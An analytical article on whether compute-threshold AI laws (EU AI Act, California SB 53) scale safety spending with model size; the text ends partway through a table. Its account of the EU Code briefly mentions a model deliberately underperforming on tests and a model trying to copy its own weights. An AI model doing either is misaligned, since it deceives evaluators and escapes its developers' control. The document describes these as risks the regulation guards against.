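# Do compute-threshold laws make AI safety spending rise with model scale?

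## Compute thresholds, safety spending and how a law could link them

A compute-threshold law places extra duties on developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models that took more than a set amount of computation to train. The best-known examples are the European Union's AI Act (2024) and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, September 2025). Both aim at the few companies that build the largest and most capable models. Among other things, those companies must assess their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

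These duties cost money and are triggered by model size, so developers under such laws would plausibly spend more on safety as their models grow. Whether they do depends on what the duties are, how their cost changes with scale, and how much the developers would have spent anyway. "Safety effort" here means the money, staff and computing that go into evaluations, safeguards, security and research meant to reduce harm from models.

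### What training compute measures

Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the Californian threshold, would need about ten thousand of these chips running for a year.

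A developer can also estimate training compute before training starts, because it chooses the model's size and the amount of training data in advance. A common approximation multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. By this formula, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

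That is a large part of the appeal to lawmakers. A test of dangerous abilities is a more direct measure, but its results arrive only once the model exists, and by then somebody could already have stolen it. Heim and Koessler add that compute is cheap to calculate and that an outside party, such as the cloud company renting out the chips, could check it without seeing the model's design. It also tracks cost. They put the chip time for a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7 million and for a 10^26 run at about $70 million, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. And it is awkward to game, because a developer that trains with less compute to stay under the line will generally get a weaker model. (The outside check remains mostly theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that regulators still rely on the developers' own figures.)

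The argument depends most on the link between compute and capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tested that link on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance at the frontier, but only 32 percent across all 809 models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach one fixed, modest score fell fifty-fold over the period. High compute is therefore decent evidence that a model is near the frontier, but low compute is much weaker evidence that a model is harmless.

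The link has probably weakened since the period those data cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes the growing importance of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and of test-time compute, which a model uses while answering. In an illustration from Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass would take perhaps only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts. The compute thresholds Ansari surveys attach no duty to test-time compute.

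The danger a model poses depends on its capability, but also on who uses it and how well society can absorb an attack or a failure. For this reason, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use it as an initial filter to pick out models worth examining, then base the required protections on that examination. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. If lawmakers take this advice, the amount of safety work above the threshold will depend on the results of the examination, and only loosely on the FLOP count.

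### From Executive Order 14110 to SB 53

The United States was the first to use compute thresholds on a large scale. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The companies had to describe their training plans, their protections against theft of the model weights (the trained parameters), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Secretary set other conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order set no minimum for how much testing a company had to do or how good its security had to be.

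Executive Order 14148 revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 (White House, 2025). By then, the EU had set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the AI Act, ten times lower than the US order's. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk".

California needed two attempts to pass a compute-threshold law. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, used a training cost of $100 million as a threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened experts to propose something better (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), advised against using training compute alone. SB 53 followed three months later. It applies a compute threshold to all its duties and adds a revenue test for the heaviest ones.

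The federal government has since taken a different approach. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), defines "covered frontier models" by a classified benchmark of hacking ability, without reference to compute, and developers take part voluntarily.

### Gate, schedule or ratio

The claim under test is that more compute makes models more capable, more capable models can do more damage, and so the effort to keep them safe has to grow as well. A law with a compute threshold might bring this about automatically, without legislators having to set a safety budget. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes compute thresholds in its brief *Measuring Training Compute* as a way to keep safety measures "proportionate to model capabilities". SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), refers to developers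 taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but the phrase appears in the legislature's findings, which are not binding.

A compute threshold only determines when duties begin. What happens as models grow beyond that point depends on the law's design, and there are at least three distinct designs.

Under a **gate**, duties begin at the threshold and stay the same above it. A developer at twice the threshold has the same duties as one at a hundred times the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to US banking, where the Federal Reserve applies heightened scrutiny to banks with $250 billion or more in assets. They also point out that a threshold's basic weakness is drawing one sharp line through risks, most of which vary continuously.

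A **schedule** makes the duties grow with model size. The clearest examples are in proposals for international treaties, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) tabulates. Two of them would license or monitor training runs above 10^25 FLOP and prohibit runs above 10^27; a stricter one starts regulating at 10^22 and prohibits at 10^24. These schedules govern permission more than spending, since a developer spends nothing on making a prohibited model safe. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches a domestic version in which a requirement to give advance notice of a training run becomes a requirement to assess its risks, and eventually to get official approval. Those duties tighten over the years as AI in general becomes more capable, so two models of different sizes could face the same rules in the same year.

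A **ratio** requires a developer to put a fixed share of some total, such as its research compute, into safety. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 does this.

Real laws can combine a gate with a schedule. One of the duties behind SB 53's gate is to write a frontier AI framework, a public document in which the developer says how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. In it the developer must define its own capability thresholds, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds", and describe how it applies mitigations based on the results. The law can therefore produce a schedule, but the developer writes it and decides how steeply it rises. Finding out whether spending rises with scale requires measuring it, because the text of the statute doesn't settle the question.

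### Elasticity

The measure economists use for this sort of question is elasticity: the percentage by which spending rises when model scale rises by one percent. If S is safety spending, C is training compute and the elasticity ε is constant, then

S = k × C^ε

where k is a constant. Dividing both sides by C gives the ratio of safety spending to scale:

S / C = k × C^(ε − 1)

As models grow, the ratio stays constant if ε equals 1 and rises if ε is above 1. If ε is below 1, the ratio falls, even though safety spending in dollars may rise every year. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, a model ten times larger comes with about 3.2 times the safety spending, so the ratio falls by more than two-thirds.

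Under a pure gate with flat costs, required spending has an elasticity of zero everywhere above the threshold. Required spending jumps at the threshold itself, so anyone who compares a developer just below it with one far above it will find that the larger one spends more, and may mistake that single jump for a steady rise with scale. A ratio has an elasticity of exactly 1 with respect to whatever total the law names. A schedule can have any elasticity its drafters choose.

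How fast safety spending must grow to keep its share depends on the total it is measured against. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold, partly because chips keep getting cheaper. These rates imply that training cost has an elasticity of about 0.78 with respect to compute (the logarithm of 3.5 divided by the logarithm of 5). A safety budget in dollars would therefore need an elasticity of only about 0.78 to keep its share of training costs, while a safety allotment in FLOP would need an elasticity of 1 to keep its share of training compute. The rule that the safety share holds up only if elasticity is at least 1 assumes that scale and the total grow at the same rate.

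A model's training compute also differs from the total compute its developer used to develop it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving discarded versions out of the training compute count, so the same percentage of training compute and of research compute can be quite different amounts.

At these growth rates, the cost of a fixed requirement quickly shrinks as a share of training cost. Suppose the duties cost $10 million for a model that costs $100 million to train, or 10 percent. If training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and the duties don't change, the share falls to 2.9 percent after one year and 0.8 percent after two. Belfield expects compliance to be "a small fraction of the overall cost of development" and counts this as a point in favour of compute thresholds. That is good for industry, but it counts against the claim that these laws make safety spending rise with model scale, at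 least if the fraction is small because the duties stay fixed.

### What the law adds

Even a requirement that kept pace with scale might change nothing, if developers were already doing more than it demanded. Let R be the safety effort the law requires and V the voluntary baseline, the effort the developer would make if the law did not exist. The additional spending, A, is then

A = max(0, R − V)

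If the law requires $20 million of work and the developer would have done $5 million of it anyway, the law adds $15 million. If the developer would have spent $50 million on the same work, the law adds nothing. In both cases, $20 million of the developer's work meets legal duties, so compliance costs alone are a poor measure of how much safety effort a law has caused.

The big companies were already spending something on safety before the laws. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were voluntarily publishing frontier AI frameworks, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the statute as an attempt to make voluntary commitments enforceable.

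If V grows past a flat R, A falls to zero. An entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* from November 2026 estimates that Anthropic, a leading developer, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, with spending growing about fourfold a year. Suppose a developer on that path spends the equivalent of 1 percent of its compute bill on safety work of the kind the law requires (V), and the law requires a flat $20 million (R). Both figures are invented. In the first year, V is about $4 million and the law adds nearly $16 million. In the second, V is $17 million and the law adds less than $3 million. By the third, V is $69 million, and from then on A is zero however large the models become.

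This result depends on V growing with scale, which isn't guaranteed. A developer in a tight race might hold its safety budget flat or cut it, and then a requirement that had been adding nothing would start to bind. A law with A equal to zero can still be worth having as a floor, but it doesn't cause the spending above that floor. Nobody observes V once a law is in place, and some spending that looks voluntary may be a response to laws that companies expected.

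### Five kinds of safety effort

So far R and V have been single sums, as if safety effort were one substance. It is more useful to split it into five kinds:

- paperwork: frameworks, reports and notices to regulators;
- evaluations: tests of what a model can do and how it behaves;
- safeguards: measures that stop a model from doing harm or helping others to do it, such as filters and monitoring;
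- security: protection of the model weights against theft and tampering;
- research: work on methods that do not exist yet or do not work well enough.

The formula for additional spending applies to each kind of spending separately, and the results can differ from the result for the total. For example, a law might require $2 million of paperwork and $8 million of evaluations from a developer that would voluntarily spend $0.5 million on paperwork, $30 million on evaluations and $100 million on research. The developer's total voluntary spending (V, $130.5 million) is far above the total required (R, $10 million), so the law adds nothing by that measure. When each kind is counted separately, the law adds $1.5 million, all of it on paperwork. If the developer cuts its research budget by the same amount to cover this, its total safety spending does not rise.

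Executive Order 14110 covered evaluations, safeguards and security, but it only required developers to report on them. SB 53 goes further. Large developers must implement a safety framework as well as publish it, and the framework must cover risk assessment, mitigations and the security of unreleased weights. Safety research is not among the ten subjects the statute requires the framework to address.

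## Which models and developers the thresholds cover

The AI Act's extra duties apply to individual models, whatever the size of the company behind them. SB 53 covers companies that have trained or begun to train a large enough model, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with high revenue. A start-up with one very large model and no income would therefore face all the EU duties but only California's lighter ones.

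### The EU procedure

Only a general-purpose AI model can count as a model with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model generally qualifies as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The rules don't cover a model that meets these criteria but can only do a narrow task, such as transcribing speech. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

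*Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets out two routes to systemic-risk status. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model by its own decision.

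A developer that crosses the threshold, or learns that it will, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The deadline often falls before training starts, because the Commission expects developers to estimate total compute when they plan the main training run and allocate chips to it. In the notification, the developer gives its estimate to two significant figures and explains how it calculated it. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring, since later training adds to the total. The Commission treats everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run as the same model, before and after release, so successive updates could take an existing model over the threshold.

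Which compute counts toward the total can determine whether a model near the threshold is covered. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), developers must include the compute they use to generate synthetic training data, even data they later discard. They leave out failed experiments, research-only runs, evaluations and the training of auxiliary models. Their estimate must be accurate to within 30 percent.

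Under *Article 52* in the European Commission's text, the developer may also contest the classification by submitting arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof and can offer benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because in the Commission's view a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk, and the safeguards are part of the work the law requires. The duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments and end only if it accepts them. The developer must notify again if the facts change substantially.

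This right may become more important with time. The Commission says that "the most advanced models" doesn't refer to a fixed level of capability. It will also consider how far a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. As the frontier advances, the developer of a model just above the threshold should find it easier to argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced. The EU's rule is therefore less static than a fixed threshold would be, although each developer has to make its own case at its own expense.

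The Commission can also bring a model below the threshold under the rules by designating it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. If at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model, the Commission presumes that the model has a high impact on the market. A developer can ask for reassessment six months after designation, but only with new reasons.

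*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this route to designate ESM3, a protein-generating model that its developer trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The argument rests partly on the kind of data the model takes in and produces, and Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of a relevant data type. But ESM3 would also have to qualify as a general-purpose model, and the Commission's rule of thumb for that mentions language, images and video, not proteins.

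Under a separate rule, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, and the original has systemic risk, the limit is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same amount of new training data requires more compute on a larger model. It concedes that few modifications currently exceed the limit. If a modification does, and the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is also classed as having systemic risk and the company must notify the Commission.

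### California and other states

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

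Unlike the EU's rules, the statute doesn't let a developer exempt a model above 10^26 operations by arguing that it is harmless, and it doesn't let officials extend the law to a dangerous model below that threshold. This makes the law simpler to apply, but also more dependent on the threshold being set correctly.

Brookings reports a worry that developers might stay just under 10^26 FLOP or arrange their business to avoid the revenue test. A company that can afford a training run of this size is unlikely to want to keep its revenue below $500 million, so staying under the compute threshold seems the likelier tactic.

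Bommasani and colleagues noted that lawmakers in New York and Illinois were considering related bills in 2025. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed that June applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, including by adding the $500 million revenue test.

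### One model against both thresholds

Suppose that a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Six times the parameters times the tokens gives

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is 2.4 times the EU threshold and about a quarter of California's. An error of 30 percent in either direction wouldn't change the result, since the total would still lie between 1.7 × 10^25 and 3.1 × 10^25. (If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models now do, the formula takes that smaller number. Two models that look equally large on paper can therefore fall on opposite sides of a threshold.)

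Suppose the company then had the model write 5 trillion tokens of synthetic data for its own further training. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training, so generating the data adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the EU total to 2.6 × 10^25. Training on the data adds another 6 × 10^24. The model is still far below 10^26, and if the company has no larger one, SB 53 doesn't apply to the company, however high its revenue.

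A second company could use up to 8 × 10^24 FLOP to adapt the original 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP model before the EU treated that company as a provider. That is enough to train the model on another 6.7 trillion tokens, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires.

### Who can change the numbers

The Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the Act itself. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, for example as algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient.

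The Commission has been slow to use this power. By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The consolidated text of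 27 July 2026 has the original figure.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year from 1 January 2027 and to recommend updates. The updates take effect only if the legislature passes a new bill.

Frontier training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, which is an argument for raising it. But developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, which is an argument for lowering it. The right choice depends on the threshold's purpose. The AI Act's definition is relative to the most advanced models, which supports raising the threshold over time. SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, so frontier growth is a weaker reason to raise its threshold, because a model that could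 help someone build a weapon doesn't become less dangerous when better models exist.

### How many models and companies

Epoch AI counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two above 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025) cite these figures in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* and forecast their growth. They projected that the total compute available for AI would grow at a median rate of 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 40 percent of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the forecast 1,000 times.

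| Models at the end of each year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

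*Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. The first three rows are running totals.*

By this forecast, about 77 models should be above the EU threshold at the end of 2026 and about 24 above California's. This is consistent with Bertuzzi's April 2026 report that tens of models would pass 10^25 in the following months. When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, every actual count fell within their intervals, but this is a weak test because the method was fitted to the same years. The forecast counts are more likely to be too low than too high, because the underlying database includes only "notable" models.

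The forecast could overstate how many models are under legal duties, because some large models are available only in China, outside the reach of the EU rules, and developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It could also understate the number, because it ignores modifications, and a big enough modification creates a new provider with its own duties.

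The thresholds cover far fewer companies than models, because each of the main developers has several large models. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The EU's rules should cover more, because their threshold is ten times lower and they have no revenue test.

In these forecasts, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP more than triples between 2025 and 2028. If each model cost its developer the same fixed sum in compliance, total compliance spending on them would more than triple too. A rise in the industry's total safety spending would therefore not by itself show that larger models get more safety work.

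The last row of the table suggests a different kind of threshold, which Kumar and Manning call "frontier-connected". It would cover models within some distance of the largest one so far. The number of new models covered each year would stay at around 15, so a regulator would have a steadier workload. But a developer could lose its duties just because a competitor trained a larger model, without its own model becoming any safer.

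### Has any model passed 10^26 FLOP?

Epoch AI had counted two models above SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP by April 2025, five months before Governor Newsom signed the law. Brookings is therefore wrong to say that no current model meets the threshold and that it is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. The gap was never that large in this period. Kumar and Manning list Google's Gemini Ultra, from 2023, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, at 3.8 × 10^25, which are below the threshold by factors of two and about two and a half. The Brookings article also seems inconsistent, since it says that five to eight companies already fall under the law, but a company isn't a frontier developer unless it has trained or is training a model above 10^26 FLOP.

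Cost estimates support the same conclusion. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips run at 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed during pre-training and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs between $120 million and $560 million, more than Heim and Koessler's $70 million. Even $560 million is about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026, by the Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier.

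That doesn't put every flagship model above the threshold. GPT-4o took less compute than the older Gemini Ultra, so a newer flagship needn't be larger. Developers also sell smaller, cheaper models alongside their main ones. The safest reading is that the largest developers are past 10^26 and SB 53 applies to them, while many widely used models, including GPT-4o, are above the EU threshold but below California's.

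### What training compute leaves out

The thresholds measured scale when most of a model's capability came from a single training run, but developers now use much of their compute for other work.

Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on the final training runs of their released models with their total spending on R&D compute. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's earlier estimates for 2024. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they used documents from the companies' January 2026 stock market listings and estimated the cost of each final run from the model's FLOP count.

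| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to autumn 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one uncertain estimate for a video model. Without its video models, the share is about 12 percent. These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final run's share of the actual operations is probably somewhat higher.

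If every developer put the same small share of its research compute into final runs, such as a tenth, training compute would rise and fall with the total and would still measure scale well. Three companies are too few to show whether the share is stable. If it falls as developers grow, training compute will understate how fast their research is expanding, and safety spending that keeps pace with training compute will grow more slowly than the research. The thresholds would not capture this difference, since the EU's count leaves out failed experiments and research-only runs, and SB 53 counts only the compute that goes into the model.

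The count also leaves out compute that a model uses after training, except what goes into synthetic data. Ansari adds that a model of modest ability can become much more capable when a developer connects it to tools, memory and a program that lets it work in a loop. Ansari also points out that developers can compress capable models until they run on consumer hardware, where no cloud company could monitor them. Mertens and colleagues found that compute still explained most of the differences between frontier models up to March 2025, so Ansari goes too far for that period in concluding that "training compute determines capability" is now false at the frontier. But the test Mertens and colleagues used would have missed much of what tools and long working time add.

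Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also makes training compute a weaker measure of capability. The developer gains some of the stronger model's ability without repeating the work behind it. Denain and Wu report Anthropic's statement that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model, for this purpose. The compute used to develop Claude wouldn't appear in MiniMax's total. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier may be able to skip costly experiments by learning from the leaders, but they consider their evidence inconclusive because MiniMax fits the pattern and Z.ai doesn't.

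Progress in algorithms can also let models with dangerous abilities fall below the thresholds. Suppose a dangerous ability first appeared in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed to reproduce it fell at the fifty-fold rate that Mertens and colleagues measured, developers could do so with 2 × 10^24 FLOP about two and a half years later, which is below both thresholds. This could happen without anyone trying to avoid the law. Developers could also avoid it deliberately, since they have some freedom to reuse existing models or shift work from training to use.

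### Is a crude filter good enough?

According to Ansari's summary, Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted because they assume a stable relationship between training compute and capability, which the evidence doesn't support. In Hooker's view, more compute doesn't reliably mean more risk either, because risk depends so much on how people use a model. Heim and Koessler defended using compute that same year, but only as a first filter.

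The two positions are therefore closer than they sound. They differ on how much harm a filter's mistakes do. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer wastes some money on an examination, but a dangerous model that it misses is never examined, however careful the second stage is. So Heim and Koessler's defence depends on dangerous models staying above the threshold, and Hooker gives reasons to expect that they won't.

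Events since 2024 have mostly supported Hooker's factual claims. Models that reason at length have become standard, so training compute now explains less of what a model can do, and capable models keep getting cheaper to train. The thresholds have also become less selective among the largest models. Kumar and Manning count four models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 and expect 77 by the end of 2026. Regulators that planned to examine a handful of models closely will have to do the same for dozens or examine many of them only briefly.

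Heim and Koessler's view on policy has held up better. According to Ansari, researchers increasingly agree that thresholds are useful for initial screening but not enough on their own. The EU's procedure is fairly close to what Heim and Koessler recommended, since developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The procedure's value will depend on whether the Commission uses its power to designate models, which requires staff and a willingness to single out a company.

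Hooker's objection applies more strongly to California's law, which can't cover a model below 10^26 FLOP however dangerous it turns out to be. The annual review can only result in a proposal for a different number or definition, which the legislature would have to adopt.

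## What EU law requires of models above the threshold

A company whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP takes on four legal duties beyond those that apply to every general-purpose model. The AI Act uses the term "provider" for the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market.

The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires every provider to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and to show it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Providers must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers are exempt from the duties to keep technical documentation and to inform companies that build on the model, unless the model has systemic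 risk.

None of this requires a provider to make its model safer. The work also grows little with the model's size, since describing a very large model takes about as long as describing a small one.

*Article 55*, as RGPD reproduces it, adds the duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing (red-teaming);
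- assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that come with the most advanced capabilities;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The duty to mitigate risk is the most likely to make spending rise with scale, because the Act sets no upper limit on it. But the article doesn't specify how many tests are enough or how strong the safeguards must be. Most providers look for these details in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that independent experts wrote for the Commission, which published it in July 2025.

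### One model's path through the Code

The Code covers systemic risk in its Safety and Security chapter, which contains ten commitments. The full text is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Suppose a provider that has signed the chapter is training a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and expects it to be better at finding software flaws than any of the provider's earlier models.

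The provider first needs a framework for managing systemic risk, much like the one SB 53 requires. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model is above the threshold, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy. In the framework, the provider divides each main risk into tiers based on what a model can do, describes the safeguards each tier would need, and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. It also chooses trigger points for quick tests during development. A trigger can be an amount of training compute, a date or a stage of development, so the provider can tie some testing to compute but doesn't have to.

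Next, the provider identifies the model's risks. It must always include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also consider others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk it identifies, the provider writes scenarios, such as a criminal group using the model to break into hospital networks.

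It then analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how the harm could happen, and estimating its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate", but the requirements for testing are stricter. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario, and they must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards and a compute budget large enough for long and repeated runs. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days of testing for most risks. It doesn't set a figure for the compute budget, but more capable models can work on longer tasks, so adequate testing should use more compute as models improve.

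Independent outside evaluators must test the model too. The provider can go without them if it searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

The provider then decides whether the risks are acceptable by comparing the results with its own risk tiers, adding a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail. Suppose the hacking tests put the model in a higher tier than any of the provider's earlier models. If the provider judges the risk unacceptable, it can't proceed as planned. It has to strengthen the safeguards, restrict or delay the release as necessary, and repeat the assessment. Safeguards can include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users.

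The provider separately commits to security against theft and decides which attackers it must be able to keep out. These have to include insiders, and outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and €1 million to spend. Under the chapter, insiders can include the model itself, which might try to copy its own weights. The provider can replace the measures the chapter lists, such as encryption and background checks, with others that achieve the same aim.

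A provider should send the AI Office a Model Report by the day it releases a model. The provider uses the report to justify its decision to proceed, give the relevant test results with at least five random samples from each test, and outline its development plans for the next six months. A provider that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

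After release, the provider monitors how people use the model and gives a number of outside evaluators free access for further tests. While the model is among the provider's most capable, the provider generally updates the report every six months. It must also update the report if new tools or more test-time compute make the model materially more capable. This partly makes up for the threshold ignoring test-time compute, because a provider that uses more of it to make a model stronger has to assess the model again, even if the training compute hasn't changed.

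The deadline for a first report on a serious incident runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved. It is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, fundamental rights or the environment.

### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the other signatories are small European firms, for which that chapter may never matter. Meta is the most prominent company that hasn't signed, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't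 on the list either.

Companies that don't sign the Code have the same legal duties. Under *Article 55*, they must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, and they must work out for themselves what "adequate" means. The Commission has said that it will place more trust in signatories and that other companies should expect more requests for information, as Christoph notes. Meta could in principle comply with a cheaper set of measures than the Code's, or spend more on lawyers and less on testing. Compliance could also cost it more than following the Code would, since the Act doesn't limit what the Commission can require as adequate.

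### Which duties grow with capability

The table sorts the duties by how their content changes as models become more capable. The wording comes from the Act and the Code, and the last column is an interpretation of it.

| Duty | Kind of safety effort | Key wording | Change with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, copyright policy, training summary | Paperwork | "at a minimum" a fixed list of items | Almost none |
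| Framework and Model Report | Paperwork | detail "proportionate to the systemic risks" | Some, as there are more risks to explain |
| Incident reporting | Paperwork | resources "appropriate for the severity" | Depends on incidents |
| Evaluation | Evaluations | "at least state-of-the-art" | Grows, as harder tests take longer |
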